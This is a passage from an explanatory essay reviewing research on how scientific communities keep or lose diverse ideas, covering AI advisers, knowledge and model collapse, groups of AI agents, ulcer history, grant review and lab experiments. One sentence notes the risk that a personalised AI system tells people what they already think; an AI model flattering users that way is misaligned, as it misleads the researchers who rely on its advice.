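The advantage of sparse networks depends on the assumption that people learn from each other by copying. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models people who can also work together to find solutions that neither would have reached alone. Sparse networks still did better when people mostly copied, but dense networks did better when people mostly collaborated. Groups in dense networks could get both benefits by collaborating first and copying later.

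In *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) changed the copying rule but not the network. In one community of 100, people copied their best-performing neighbour. In another, they copied a random neighbour who was doing better than they were. The second community was slower and did worse at first, but it ended with higher scores in over 74% of the parameter settings, and in all of those where people copied less often than every round. Adding links lowered the first community's final scores, but the second stayed as accurate.

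How often people copy each other matters because a variety of approaches helps only if people have time to develop them. Suppose small improvements to approach B lead to D, while small improvements to C, which is somewhat better than B, lead to E, the best approach of all. If people copy only the best current approach, they all adopt C and eventually find E. If they copy any approach better than their own, some adopt B and others adopt C. If those using B then find D before anyone finds E, everyone may switch to D and never discover E. When people copy less often, those using C are more likely to find E before they switch.

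When Wu mixed the two rules in one community, people who copied the best did well early and later benefited from the others' exploration. So each person has a reason to leave the exploring to someone else, as patients do in the treatment example. But Wu's rule requires much less of people than testing a weak hypothesis, because nobody who follows it ever adopts an approach that scores lower than their own.

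### One adviser for everybody

An AI system that recommends the same leading approach to every user puts the whole community in touch with one successful team. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned that this could produce scientific monocultures, in which one way of producing knowledge crowds out the alternatives. They distinguish a monoculture of *knowing*, where scientists favour the questions and methods that suit AI tools, from a monoculture of *knowers*, where one social standpoint shapes what scientists ask and how they read the evidence. Scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test, an error that Messeri and Crockett call the illusion of exploratory breadth. They do not estimate the size of these risks.

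Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, used an NK landscape to find out when a monoculture of knowing would do harm. Their communities have 100 members, which can stand for research teams, and each team faces 20 choices. An AI system can advise on ten of them, such as how to screen molecules by computer. It cannot advise on the other ten, such as how to involve patients in a trial. Each team has the expertise to experiment with 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 choices. In every round it does one of three things:

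- With a probability of 10% or 20%, it looks at the teams it has links to and copies all 20 choices of the most successful one.
- If it does not do that, it may ask the AI system. The share of these remaining rounds that teams spend on AI, called the use rate, ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%.
- Otherwise it changes one choice within its own expertise.

A team keeps a change only if its score rises. The uniform version of the AI system gives every team the ten AI-related choices of the community's best team, regardless of the receiving team's other ten choices. This is the same mistake as copying machine learning without the database, but on a larger scale.

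How often the mistake occurs depends on how cleanly the problem splits into the part AI can handle and the part it can't. Fazelpour and colleagues measured this by the share of each choice's dependencies that lie in its own half of the problem. In the main runs, each choice's value depends on that choice and nine others. At a share of 60%, six of these ten dependencies are in the same half, and at 100% all of them are. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of otherwise identical communities without AI.

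When the share was at least 80%, uniform advice improved the final results, mainly if teams used it at low to moderate rates. At 70% or less, it made little difference at best and did harm when teams used it at high rates. Communities with less expertise, whose teams could experiment with only five choices, kept a small benefit because the AI system filled gaps in what they could try. Where teams could experiment with 15, early gains often turned into losses.

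Uniform advice reduced transient diversity by 25% on average, measured as the number of choices on which two teams differed, averaged over all pairs and summed over the rounds. But the loss of diversity did not by itself predict harm. Diversity fell a great deal on problems that split cleanly, where results improved, and fell less on tightly linked problems, where results stagnated or got worse. Researchers who find that scientists become more alike after adopting AI therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the scientists have agreed on something good.

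The harm had two causes. Teams agreed too early, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, settling on the best approach known early on and no longer looking for better ones. They also lost time, because a team that rejects unsuitable advice has used a round in which it could have tried something itself. If teams copy colleagues in 10% of rounds and consult AI in three-quarters of the rest, their own experiments fall from 90% of all rounds to 22.5%. Colleagues also have fewer new approaches to learn from.

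### Randomised and personalised advice

Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. A randomised adviser picks a team at random from the top tenth and passes on its ten AI-related choices. A personalised adviser looks at the user's whole approach and recommends the one change to the user's ten AI-related choices that would raise their score the most.

| Advice | Problem splits completely | Parts depend heavily on each other |
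|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Helps, less so at high use | Little or no benefit, harm at high use |
| Randomised | Helps, even at high use | Little or no benefit, harm at high use |
| Personalised | Helps slightly less than randomised | Helps substantially |

Randomising advice reduces premature agreement, but it doesn't make the advice suit the user. On a tightly linked problem, it only changes which unsuitable advice each team receives. Personalised advice suits the user by design. It also sends different teams in different directions, so it preserved diversity or slightly increased it at low use rates.

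The researchers also checked whether fit with the user explains the difference. They built an adviser that copied all ten choices from another team, as the uniform adviser does, but picked the team whose choices would work best for the person asking. This adviser also did much better than the uniform one.

Problems that split completely are still hard, which helps explain why personalised advice did less well on them. When all ten dependencies lie in one half, that half is as rugged as it can be, with 1,024 combinations and, by the same reasoning as before, about 93 local peaks. An adviser that recommends the best single change leads each team to a nearby peak, where the team gets stuck. An adviser that could recommend two changes at once did better. In the table of two choices, it could move the team with 70 points directly to 90 if both choices were open to AI. The improvement from two-change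 advice is probably the paper's most hopeful result for surprising discoveries, because such advice can reach a good combination even when each change looks like a mistake on its own.

Personalised advice was also much more beneficial when teams focused their experiments on the ten choices that the AI system could not handle.

These benefits depend on a large idealisation. The personalised adviser has complete information about the user's approach, including the unwritten habits of a laboratory, and about the true score that every possible change would produce. In real research, scientists run experiments to find that score. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a version that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But the simulated teams recognise bad advice immediately and lose just one round. Real researchers often ask for advice because they cannot judge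 the answer themselves, and may build on a plausible mistake for years. The simulated teams also have no beliefs, so the model leaves out the danger that a personalised system will tell people what they already think.

In an earlier version of the model, the effect of AI also depended on which activity it replaced. O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, simulated AI that gave personalised advice on four of 20 choices. Communities with this advice did best when it replaced a quarter of teams' own experiments, but they settled on an inferior approach when it replaced three-quarters of teams' copying from colleagues. In the second case, a mixed community in which only half the members had AI did better than all the others. This is a reason to keep some researchers working without the common tools, though it comes from only one of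 the two versions of the model.

### Cheap answers from the middle

Fazelpour and colleagues fixed how often teams consult AI. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) let people decide whether to consult it and made AI the easier option. Knowledge collapse is a progressive narrowing of the information people have and of what they think is worth looking for. For example, a document may still exist in an archive but have no effect because everyone considers the trip a waste of time.

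The model represents the truth about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, each of 25 people can pay full price for a sample from the whole curve (like reading a book), pay less for an AI sample that always comes from near the middle (like reading a summary), or do nothing. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the latest 100 samples, and people earn more the closer their sample brings that curve to the truth.

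Peterson measured the gap between public knowledge and the truth by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that do not overlap. With no discount on AI, the gap was 0.09 after nine generations. It was 0.22 when AI samples were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. (The paper describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but by its own numbers it is more than four times.)

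These figures depend heavily on how narrow the AI answers are. By default, the answers all fall within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, which excludes over 40% of the knowledge in the simulation. When the AI excludes only knowledge more than two standard deviations from the mean, roughly 5% of the total, the effect is minimal.

The results also depend on what each generation assumes. In the default version, a new generation arrives every ten rounds and treats existing public knowledge as the whole truth, so the next AI samples come from the middle of a curve that is already too narrow. If everyone relied entirely on AI and the truth were an ordinary bell curve, the spread of public knowledge would shrink to about 42% of the original in one generation, 17% in two and 7% in three. Without this turnover, people still lose the tails, but the loss does not get worse over time. Peterson suggests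 that AI systems could produce the same effect within a single human generation by summarising each other's summaries.

In the model, people can prevent the collapse if they notice what they are missing. As rare knowledge becomes scarcer, a sample from the tails improves public knowledge more and so earns more. People see how much each kind of sample earned in the previous round and adjust their expectations. If they adjust quickly, they go back to paying for full samples even when AI is much cheaper, but public knowledge narrows if they hardly adjust. Peterson would therefore still allow AI summaries, but suggests that for every hundred people who read the summary of a book, somebody should read the book.

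This condition is hard to meet for unpopular hypotheses. Real people rarely learn the value of ideas they never encountered, so they may adjust far more slowly than the model's fastest learners. The model also makes exploring weak hypotheses look too attractive. Every full sample comes from the true curve, so rare knowledge in the model is always correct, whereas most weak hypotheses are false. Peterson calls the curve a metaphor, and the distances don't estimate how much real knowledge AI will destroy.

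AI advice could also erode knowledge even when it is not narrow. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* presents a formal economic model in which good decisions require both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make an effort to understand their own situation also add a little to the shared knowledge. AI recommendations that suit the user's situation replace some of that effort, so people contribute less to what the community knows. Personalised advice therefore causes the problem in this model, although it was the best remedy in Fazelpour and colleagues' simulations. The models disagree because Fazelpour and colleagues set in advance how much people keep exploring, while in the economic model people explore less when advice makes it unnecessary.

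*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) assesses a knowledge-collapse model of this kind and objects that the result depends on how strongly people cut their effort in response to AI, which nobody had measured for the model. It also rejects the assumption that AI cannot add to general knowledge. That assumption is equally important in Peterson's model, where only people can reach the tails. If AI systems find new results on their own, the narrowing could slow or reverse.

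*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people can learn for themselves, copy others or copy an AI system that tracks the population's average. Models of copying often produce Rogers' paradox, in which copying takes less effort than learning alone, but as more people copy, fewer check whether the information is still right, and the population ends up no better off than if everyone had learned alone. In the simulations, the paradox persisted when people had access to AI, but disappeared when they went back to learning for themselves after a copied answer had failed. This solution depends on people noticing failures, so it does not help someone who follows adequate advice and never hears of a better option.

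### Models that train on each other's output

A similar narrowing can happen inside the AI systems. Language models learn from internet text, and a growing share of that text comes from language models. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, it first loses rare content and then declines in quality. This is called model collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of different models degrades less than a single model.

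The researchers started with identical copies of a small language model and divided a fixed collection of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 of them. Each model trained on its share and then wrote new text. They pooled and shuffled the new text, divided it equally among the models and repeated the process for ten rounds. The researchers scored the models by how well they predicted a separate set of real Wikipedia text that stayed the same throughout.

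A single model did best at first because it had all the data, but it deteriorated quickly over later rounds, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. The best number of models therefore rose with the number of rounds. For one family of models, a single model had the best average score over the first three rounds, and four models had the best average over all ten. For a larger version, with 350 million parameters instead of 125 million, the best number over ten rounds was 16. That was the most Hodel and West tried, so the true optimum may be higher.

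Dividing the data among 16 models limits the damage once most of the text is poor, because each model trains on only a sixteenth of it. Each model also receives text from models that learned different things, and that text can correct its errors. Hodel and West found that the amount of data per model could not fully explain the results, which suggests that the exchange between models also helped.

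The experiment exaggerates the danger to current systems. In the main version, all the training text after the first round was model output. When the researchers replaced 10% of it with real text in each round, the single model improved most and the differences between groups shrank, though the best number of models still rose in a similar way. Developers can keep far more than 10% human text and can select what they train on. The models were also tiny by current standards, although the larger version collapsed faster when it trained alone. The score measures how well models preserve the patterns of ordinary Wikipedia text, so a group could score well and still lose an idea that appeared in only one article.

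Answers can also narrow without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports simulations of AI systems that look up documents before they answer. The answers became narrower when a system had written those documents itself. Software that detects AI text would not fully solve this, because someone who asks a chatbot for the best films ever made and then writes about them in their own words still passes on the chatbot's list.

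### Groups of differing AI agents

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that major breakthroughs will come from groups of differing AI agents instead of one superintelligent system. They draw on research on scientific communities, including the models of Kitcher, Zollman, and Lazer and Friedman. A varied group searches more of a problem and keeps rival ideas going for longer. It can also give risky work to some members and checking to others, whereas a single investigator finds it hard to do both. Singer and Garzino Demo attribute monoculture to relying on one system, and think developers could avoid it by rewarding agents for pursuing different hypotheses.

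The most useful part of Singer and Garzino Demo's argument is their account of what counts as a different agent. Many leading models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which different parts of one network process different pieces of text. But developers train these parts together towards a single goal, so the parts share blind spots. A model that argues against its own answers has the same limitation, because its criticism will miss what its training data lacks. Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to get more variety: adding randomness to a model's answers, giving copies of it different roles, and using models with different training data or designs. They expect the third to produce the deepest differences.

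Shared blind spots make it more likely that every model will miss the same hypothesis. Suppose each model misses a promising hypothesis 80% of the time. Five models will all miss it about 33% of the time (0.8⁵) if their blind spots are independent, but 80% of the time if their blind spots are identical. Models that different companies have trained on much the same text fall somewhere in between, and exactly where has to be measured.

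Singer and Garzino Demo ran no simulations of their own, so their argument is subject to the conditions of the earlier ones. Zollman found that diversity helps only when the better method is hard to identify. In simulations by Fazelpour and colleagues, randomised advice gave teams more variety but did not help them with tightly linked problems. Disagreement among AI agents also does not always lead them to reconsider, as the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash showed. Singer and Garzino Demo write that a properly designed group would let through the successful ideas of its bolder members and filter out the rest. For weak hypotheses, this sorting is the hardest part, because the few good ones look much like the others before they are tested.

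They also argue that AI groups avoid the usual drawbacks of diversity, because disagreement causes no personal friction between models and many agents can explore different approaches at the same time for little money. This is convincing where a computer can carry out the test, as with software or a formal proof. But a clinical trial needs just as many patients whether an AI agent or a doctor proposes the treatment. In fields like medicine, a large group of varied agents would therefore add far more hypotheses than anyone could test, and whoever pays for the trials would still choose among them.

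## Neglected hypotheses in the history of science

The modeller in a simulation decides which method is better and then watches whether the community finds it, whereas a historian has to work out from old papers why real scientists missed something. Zollman and many later philosophers have used the example of peptic ulcer disease, in which sores form in the lining of the stomach or the upper intestine. For decades most doctors blamed acid, stress or both, although a bacterium was the major cause.

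### Bacteria, acid and ulcers

Researchers saw bacteria in stomach ulcers as early as 1875, but they could not tell whether any of them caused the disease. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, describe two early attempts to identify the bacterium responsible, both wrong. In 1907 and 1908 Turck investigated a common gut bacterium, but others failed to reproduce his findings. In 1915 Edward Rosenow blamed streptococci, which he thought reached the stomach through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils. Nobody could reproduce his results either. In 1940 Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients, but their study was small and inconclusive.

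Karl Schwarz summed up the acid theory of ulcers in 1910 as "no acid, no ulcer". The theory had the advantage of leading to treatments. The surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers, and in 1943 he introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve responsible for acid secretion. It worked and remained the most effective treatment until the late 1970s. Many doctors also blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

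In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined stomach tissue from 1,180 people, a fifth of them healthy, and found no bacteria. His stain was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. Freedberg and Barron had pointed this out and recommended a silver stain in a paper that Palmer cited.

The acid theory dominated for about three more decades. Then Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples, and he and the physician Barry Marshall linked them to ulcers. In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, and his stomach became inflamed. Doctors now treat most such ulcers with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

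### Did one study end the research?

Zollman wrote that "Palmer's study was too influential". On his reading, scientists were working on both theories until a single misleading result persuaded them all to drop the correct one. He thinks each scientist behaved reasonably but the community collectively reached the wrong conclusion, as in his model. The usual history supports this reading. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, note that many accounts describe researchers investigating the two hypotheses in parallel until 1954, with neither decisively confirmed or refuted.

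Radomski and colleagues checked whether anyone was still studying bacteria as a cause of ulcers when Palmer published. They searched PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers, and obtained 162 of the 183 relevant ones. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The string "acid" appeared in 145 of the papers and about 15 times per paper on average, compared with 0.4 times for "bacter".

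A second search, of all PubMed papers on peptic ulcers, allows a rough comparison of the years before and after Palmer. Ten of 2,579 papers (0.4%) matched "bacter" in 1943–53, and 13 of 3,251 (0.4%) did in 1954–64. Most of the first ten had nothing to do with the bacterial theory. If Palmer had ended an active line of research, the share should have dropped.

The method is limited because it covers only English-language journals, software assigned the subject labels of many of the papers, and citation records from the period are too sparse to show who relied on Palmer. Since the search starts in 1943, it also cannot show when or why the decline happened. Palmer may still have discouraged somebody from reviving the idea, but there is now evidence against the claim that his study ended a thriving rival programme, and little evidence for it.

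Radomski and colleagues doubt that philosophers will easily find a replacement. In a suitable case, a community would have pursued the better theory and then abandoned it, mainly because misleading results spread widely. Scientists also neglected Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift, but not for that reason. A misleading result usually starts a controversy because some readers look for mistakes.

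Nobody seems to have challenged Palmer's stain. The earlier collapse of the bacterial programme would explain this, because it left hardly anyone working on the theory, and those researchers had the most reason to check a negative result. The ulcer case therefore still illustrates a harm of neglecting a hypothesis. Šešelja and Straßer argued that the bacterial theory deserved further work in the 1950s, since its supporters could have answered each of the main objections with methods already available. But surgeons had an operation that worked, and the theory's supporters had proposed two bacteria that were both wrong. The mistake therefore looks more like that of Kitcher's chemists, who all used the most promising method, than like the effect of too much communication.

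### Why famous cases give no success rate

People who defend unpopular ideas often cite Warren and Marshall, Wegener, and Galileo, but people remember these scientists because they were right. Hardly anyone cites Rosenow as an example of persistence, though he, like Warren and Marshall, held that bacteria caused ulcers. His work was well known in its time, but the surgery he recommended to remove infected tissue did not help patients.

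Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted, can distort the history of rejected hypotheses. Suppose scientists reject 1,000 hypotheses, of which five are true. If historians remember all five true ones and only five of the false ones, half of the remembered hypotheses are true, compared with 0.5% of all those rejected.

A second bias works in the other direction. A true hypothesis that nobody has revived still counts as a failure. A historian listing failed hypotheses in 1975 would have included the bacterial theory of ulcers. Collecting more famous cases cannot correct either bias. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to list the unpopular hypotheses of a given year before knowing how they turned out, and then test them all, including the dull ones.

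### AIDS denial in South Africa

In 1987, the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg argued that HIV was harmless and did not cause AIDS. He kept defending this view after treatment trials had made it untenable. For example, a 1994 trial showed that the antiretroviral drug zidovudine cut mother-to-child transmission of HIV by about two-thirds.

Thabo Mbeki, who became president of South Africa in 1999, took the dissidents seriously and in 2000 appointed several of them, including Duesberg, to an advisory panel. His government questioned the safety of antiretroviral drugs and delayed providing them. When a manufacturer offered free nevirapine, which also protects newborns from infection, the government restricted it to a few pilot sites until the Constitutional Court ordered wider access in 2002. A national treatment programme began only in 2004.

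In *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard (2008) compared the number of people who received the drugs from 2000 to 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. They estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths and led to 35,000 babies being born with HIV. The estimate depends on their assumption that the government could have reached half of those in need by 2005, when it actually reached 23%. Botswana reached 85% that year and Namibia 71%, so the assumption was not overly optimistic. The economist Nicoli Nattrass, who used South Africa's Western Cape province as the standard, estimated a similar number of avoidable deaths, 343,000 between 1999 and 2007.

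Most of this harm came from government policy rather than from research on a weak hypothesis. The South African government acted on Duesberg's hypothesis, or at least on the doubt it created, by withholding a treatment that worked. A laboratory that tested his claims would have wasted some money. The policy put millions of people at risk, compared with 20 patients in the earlier treatment example, and there was very little left to learn. Feyerabend's defence of tenacity fails in this case unless it strictly separates pursuing an idea from basing policy on it.

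### How reviewers score novel proposals

Scientists mostly meet resistance to new ideas in less dramatic forms, such as a low score from a reviewer. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this resistance in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to judge 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease and randomly assigned 15 to each reviewer, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

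A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers measured novelty by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature, and ranked the proposals from least to most novel. After they adjusted for topic, the applicant's record and features of the text, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. Most of this drop in score occurred among the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

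The size of this penalty is doubtful. Boudreau and colleagues had the information to make the adjustments for only 689 scores. At about 14 scores per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, and the adjustments included a separate term for each keyword. Without adjustments, the penalty shrank to 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be due to chance. The study assigned reviewers at random but not novelty, so novel proposals may have been worse on average, and nobody knows which of them would have succeeded.

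In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers scored proposals about one point lower when the topic was closest to their own work than when it was furthest away. Random assignment rules out the possibility that experts simply received worse proposals. The researchers think experts notice more flaws. If so, the people who know a subject best judge its ideas most harshly, and they may often be right.

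Journal reviewers seem to treat novelty better than reviewers of research proposals do. Wadley, writing for Michigan News, reported on *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals by Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues. Reviewers favoured novel work if it was well situated in the existing literature, and they did not disagree more about novel manuscripts than about others. Karim Lakhani was an author of both studies, so the contrast is unlikely to come from a difference in outlook between research teams. A more likely explanation is that manuscripts already contain results, while reviewers of proposals have to guess them. Scientists may also never write up or submit the ideas they expect reviewers to reject.

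### Papers that take years to be recognised

Even after publication, novel work can look like a failure for several years. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed 661,643 research articles published in 2001 for 15 years. They counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals from distant fields. About 89% of articles contained no new pair. The researchers called the top 1% in each field by this measure highly novel.

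One of their examples is a 2004 article by Denk and Horstmann, which describes a microscope that photographs the surface of a piece of tissue, shaves off a thin slice and photographs the next layer. The article cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. The method became important for mapping the connections between brain cells. The article did not reach the top 1% of cited papers in biology until 2012.

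| Outcome for highly novel articles from 2001, compared with similar articles that had no new pair | Difference |
|---|---|
| Average citations over 15 years | 16% higher |
| Odds of being in the most-cited 1% | 57% higher |
| Odds of being in the least-cited tenth instead of the middle | 15% higher |
| Odds of being in the most-cited 1% by other fields' citations | 95% higher |
| Impact factor of the journal (its average citations per recent article) | 17% lower |

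A 57% increase in the odds raises a highly novel article's chance of a major success from about 1% to only about 1.6%. When Wang and colleagues counted citations for less than three years, highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited. They moved ahead from the fourth year, and the gap kept growing. Much of the delay arose because scientists in other fields, who eventually cited this work most, were slow to find it. In the articles' own fields, highly novel work had no clear advantage even after 15 years.

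These comparisons cover only published articles, so they leave out novel ideas that were never published. The main measure counted a new pair only if a later article reused it within three years, which builds a little success into the definition of novelty, though the researchers also tested other definitions. Citations measure attention, and a false claim can attract plenty of it. An article with an unusual mixture of references also may not propose an unpopular hypothesis, let alone a weak one. The finding about timing is more robust and more useful. A funder that judges scientists by two or three years of citations will undervalue those who try unusual combinations, and so will an AI system trained to predict early citations.

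### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this by studying the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research, at a median age of 61. The researchers used software that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They then measured how publication in those subfields changed after each death, compared with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

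Papers by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Because the collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, the two changes roughly cancelled out within five years. The growth came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Non-collaborators' papers in the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter hardly changed.

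The stars rarely had the means to block rivals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Outsiders apparently stayed away because they did not want to compete with a famous scientist. The increase in outsiders' work was largest after the deaths of the most eminent stars. It was smaller where the star's collaborators held influential positions, although that comparison is less certain.

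Planck was thinking of revolutions, but Azoulay and colleagues did not find any. The newcomers applied more recent ideas from elsewhere to the subfield's usual questions, and their papers did not overturn what the star had established. The newcomers did not publish more in total but moved effort from other subjects, which presumably lost something. The researchers call the effect on society ambiguous, because a dominant scientist can also help a young field by giving it shared methods, and the prospect of becoming one may encourage people to take risks early on. The study does show that a field can lose good contributions without anyone rejecting them, because the people who would have made them choose to work on something else, and a count of rejected proposals would miss this loss.

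### Funding by lottery

A lottery can reduce how much reviewers' tastes affect which ideas get funded. All proposals that pass a first review usually have the same chance, unlike in the weighted lottery described earlier. Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, 20 of them highly novel, and can pay for 20. If reviewers judge 60 to be sound, including 12 of the novel ones, each of the 60 has a one-in-three chance, and the draw funds four novel projects on average. But if reviewers' doubts about novelty affect the first review and only three of the 60 are novel, the draw funds one on average. A lottery therefore helps only if reviewers set a low bar in the first review and keep to it.

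Lotteries also discard the information in reviewers' scores. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants from the National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications, even after the researchers adjusted for the applicants' records. Reviewers can evidently tell good proposals from mediocre ones to some extent. A lottery is therefore a poor way to distribute a whole research budget, but a more reasonable way to distribute a small part of it reserved for ideas that reviewers find hard to judge.

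The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 to allocate its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative research. Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants to the scheme and received 126 replies. Of these, 63% accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40% were in favour and 37% were against.

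The survey measured whether applicants will tolerate a lottery, which funders need to know, but it didn't measure whether a lottery produces more discoveries. A small scheme could hardly provide enough data to test this. If lottery winners' papers had the same advantage as the highly novel articles from 2001, with a 1.6% chance of a major success instead of 1%, researchers would need roughly 6,000 papers from winners and as many from a comparison group to detect the difference reliably. They would also have to wait several years for citations to accumulate.

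## Experiments on how groups keep or lose variety

In a laboratory, experimenters can give many small groups the same problem, change only who sees whose work, and compare the results within hours. Nobody can rerun the history of ulcer research to make the same comparison. Many of these experiments come from the study of *cultural evolution*, which explains changes in a society's knowledge and habits by three processes: people come up with different ways of doing something (variation), learn them from one another (transmission), and prefer some to others (selection). Over generations, these processes can produce tools and methods that no individual could have invented alone.

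Much of the selection happens when people copy whoever is doing best. This spreads a good solution quickly but removes the alternatives, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, had people guess numbers and showed them how their neighbours' guesses scored. Players tended to settle on the same solution even when another was just as good.

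### A remedy that required two lines of discovery

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether keeping people partly apart preserves enough variety to matter. They recruited 144 students in Montpellier to play a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 tries at mixing a remedy for a virtual virus and earned more money for a higher total score.

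Players started with six ingredients and combined three at a time, which allows 56 different mixtures. Two of the mixtures tied for the highest score, 48 points, and each unlocked a new ingredient. One started a line of discoveries from A1 to A2 to A3, and the other started a line from B1 to B2 to B3. The next discovery required combining A3 and B3, so a group that had followed only one line got stuck. Real inventions often combine separate lines in this way, such as the lever and the wheel in a wheelbarrow.

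In 12 fully connected groups, every player saw the mixtures and scores of the other five after each try. Each of the other 12 groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 tries players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three tries and then returned to their own pair, until everyone had made one visit.

| Share of groups that found | Fully connected | Partially connected |
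|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

Every group that found both ingredients combined them. The 58.3% is a share of groups, although Arizona State University's press release about the study, *The pitfalls of knowing more*, reports it as a share of people. The main comparison is therefore seven groups out of 12 against none out of 12. If the arrangement made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 200 experiments.

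Ten of the 12 fully connected groups found either A3 or B3. If finding one had not interfered with finding the other, about two groups would have found both. But in almost 70% of cases, players adopted a useful ingredient within two tries of its discovery, and going back would then have lowered their scores. The best mixture with A1 scored more than twice as much as any mixture of the original six ingredients, so a player who had A1 would have had to give up over half their score while looking for B1. The fully connected groups led at first, but on average they reached their best remedy after 35 tries and didn't improve on it in the second half of the game.

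Players in pairs also copied whatever worked. Their groups kept both lines only because different pairs happened to start on different ones. If each pair is equally likely to start on A or B, all three will start on the same line a quarter of the time, or in three of 12 groups. All the pairs did develop the same line in three groups. In two others, the pairs started on different lines, but the less successful pairs saw a better-scoring remedy during the visits and switched to it too early.

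This kind of luck requires the pairs to choose independently. If all three had asked the same adviser which mixture to try first, they would have started on the same line, and keeping them apart would not have helped.

Derex and Boyd made lines A and B equally good, and a connected group neglected one only because somebody found the other first. The neglected line was unpopular but not weak, so the experiment is good evidence for keeping several promising approaches going but provides little evidence about testing improbable ones. Derex and Boyd also designed the task so that combining the two lines would be beneficial, which researchers in a real field cannot know in advance.

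### How much separation is best

Players in the remedy game could learn to make a new ingredient by reading the instructions, but many real skills take years to learn. A small, isolated group can lose such a skill when the few people who have it leave or die. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) describes a simulation that includes this risk.

In the simulation, 600 people live in one group or are split equally into 5, 10 or 60 groups. In each round, each person has a 0.5% chance of inventing something that builds on the most complex item they know. Everyone then copies the other members of their group, with errors that grow as items become more complex. Each person also has a 1% chance of spending the next round in another group.

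A setting called *r* determines how much invention depends on variety. To improve an item of complexity C, a person must know at least C^r different items. If r is 1, everybody meets this condition, because anyone who has reached level 3 on one line knows three items from that line. Improving a level-3 item takes four items if r is 1.3 and six if r is 1.6, so in both cases the person must also have learned something from another line.

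| How much invention depends on variety | Best arrangement of 600 people |
|---|---|
| Not at all (r = 1) | One group |
| Weakly (r = 1.3) | 5 groups of 120 |
| Strongly (r = 1.6) | 10 groups of 60 |

Sixty groups of ten never did best, because they kept losing their more complex inventions. When invention depended on variety, a single large group could have preserved complex items, but its members knew too many of the same things to invent them. The ten groups lost the benefit of separation when the chance of visiting another group rose from 1% to 10%. They became alike and produced simpler items.

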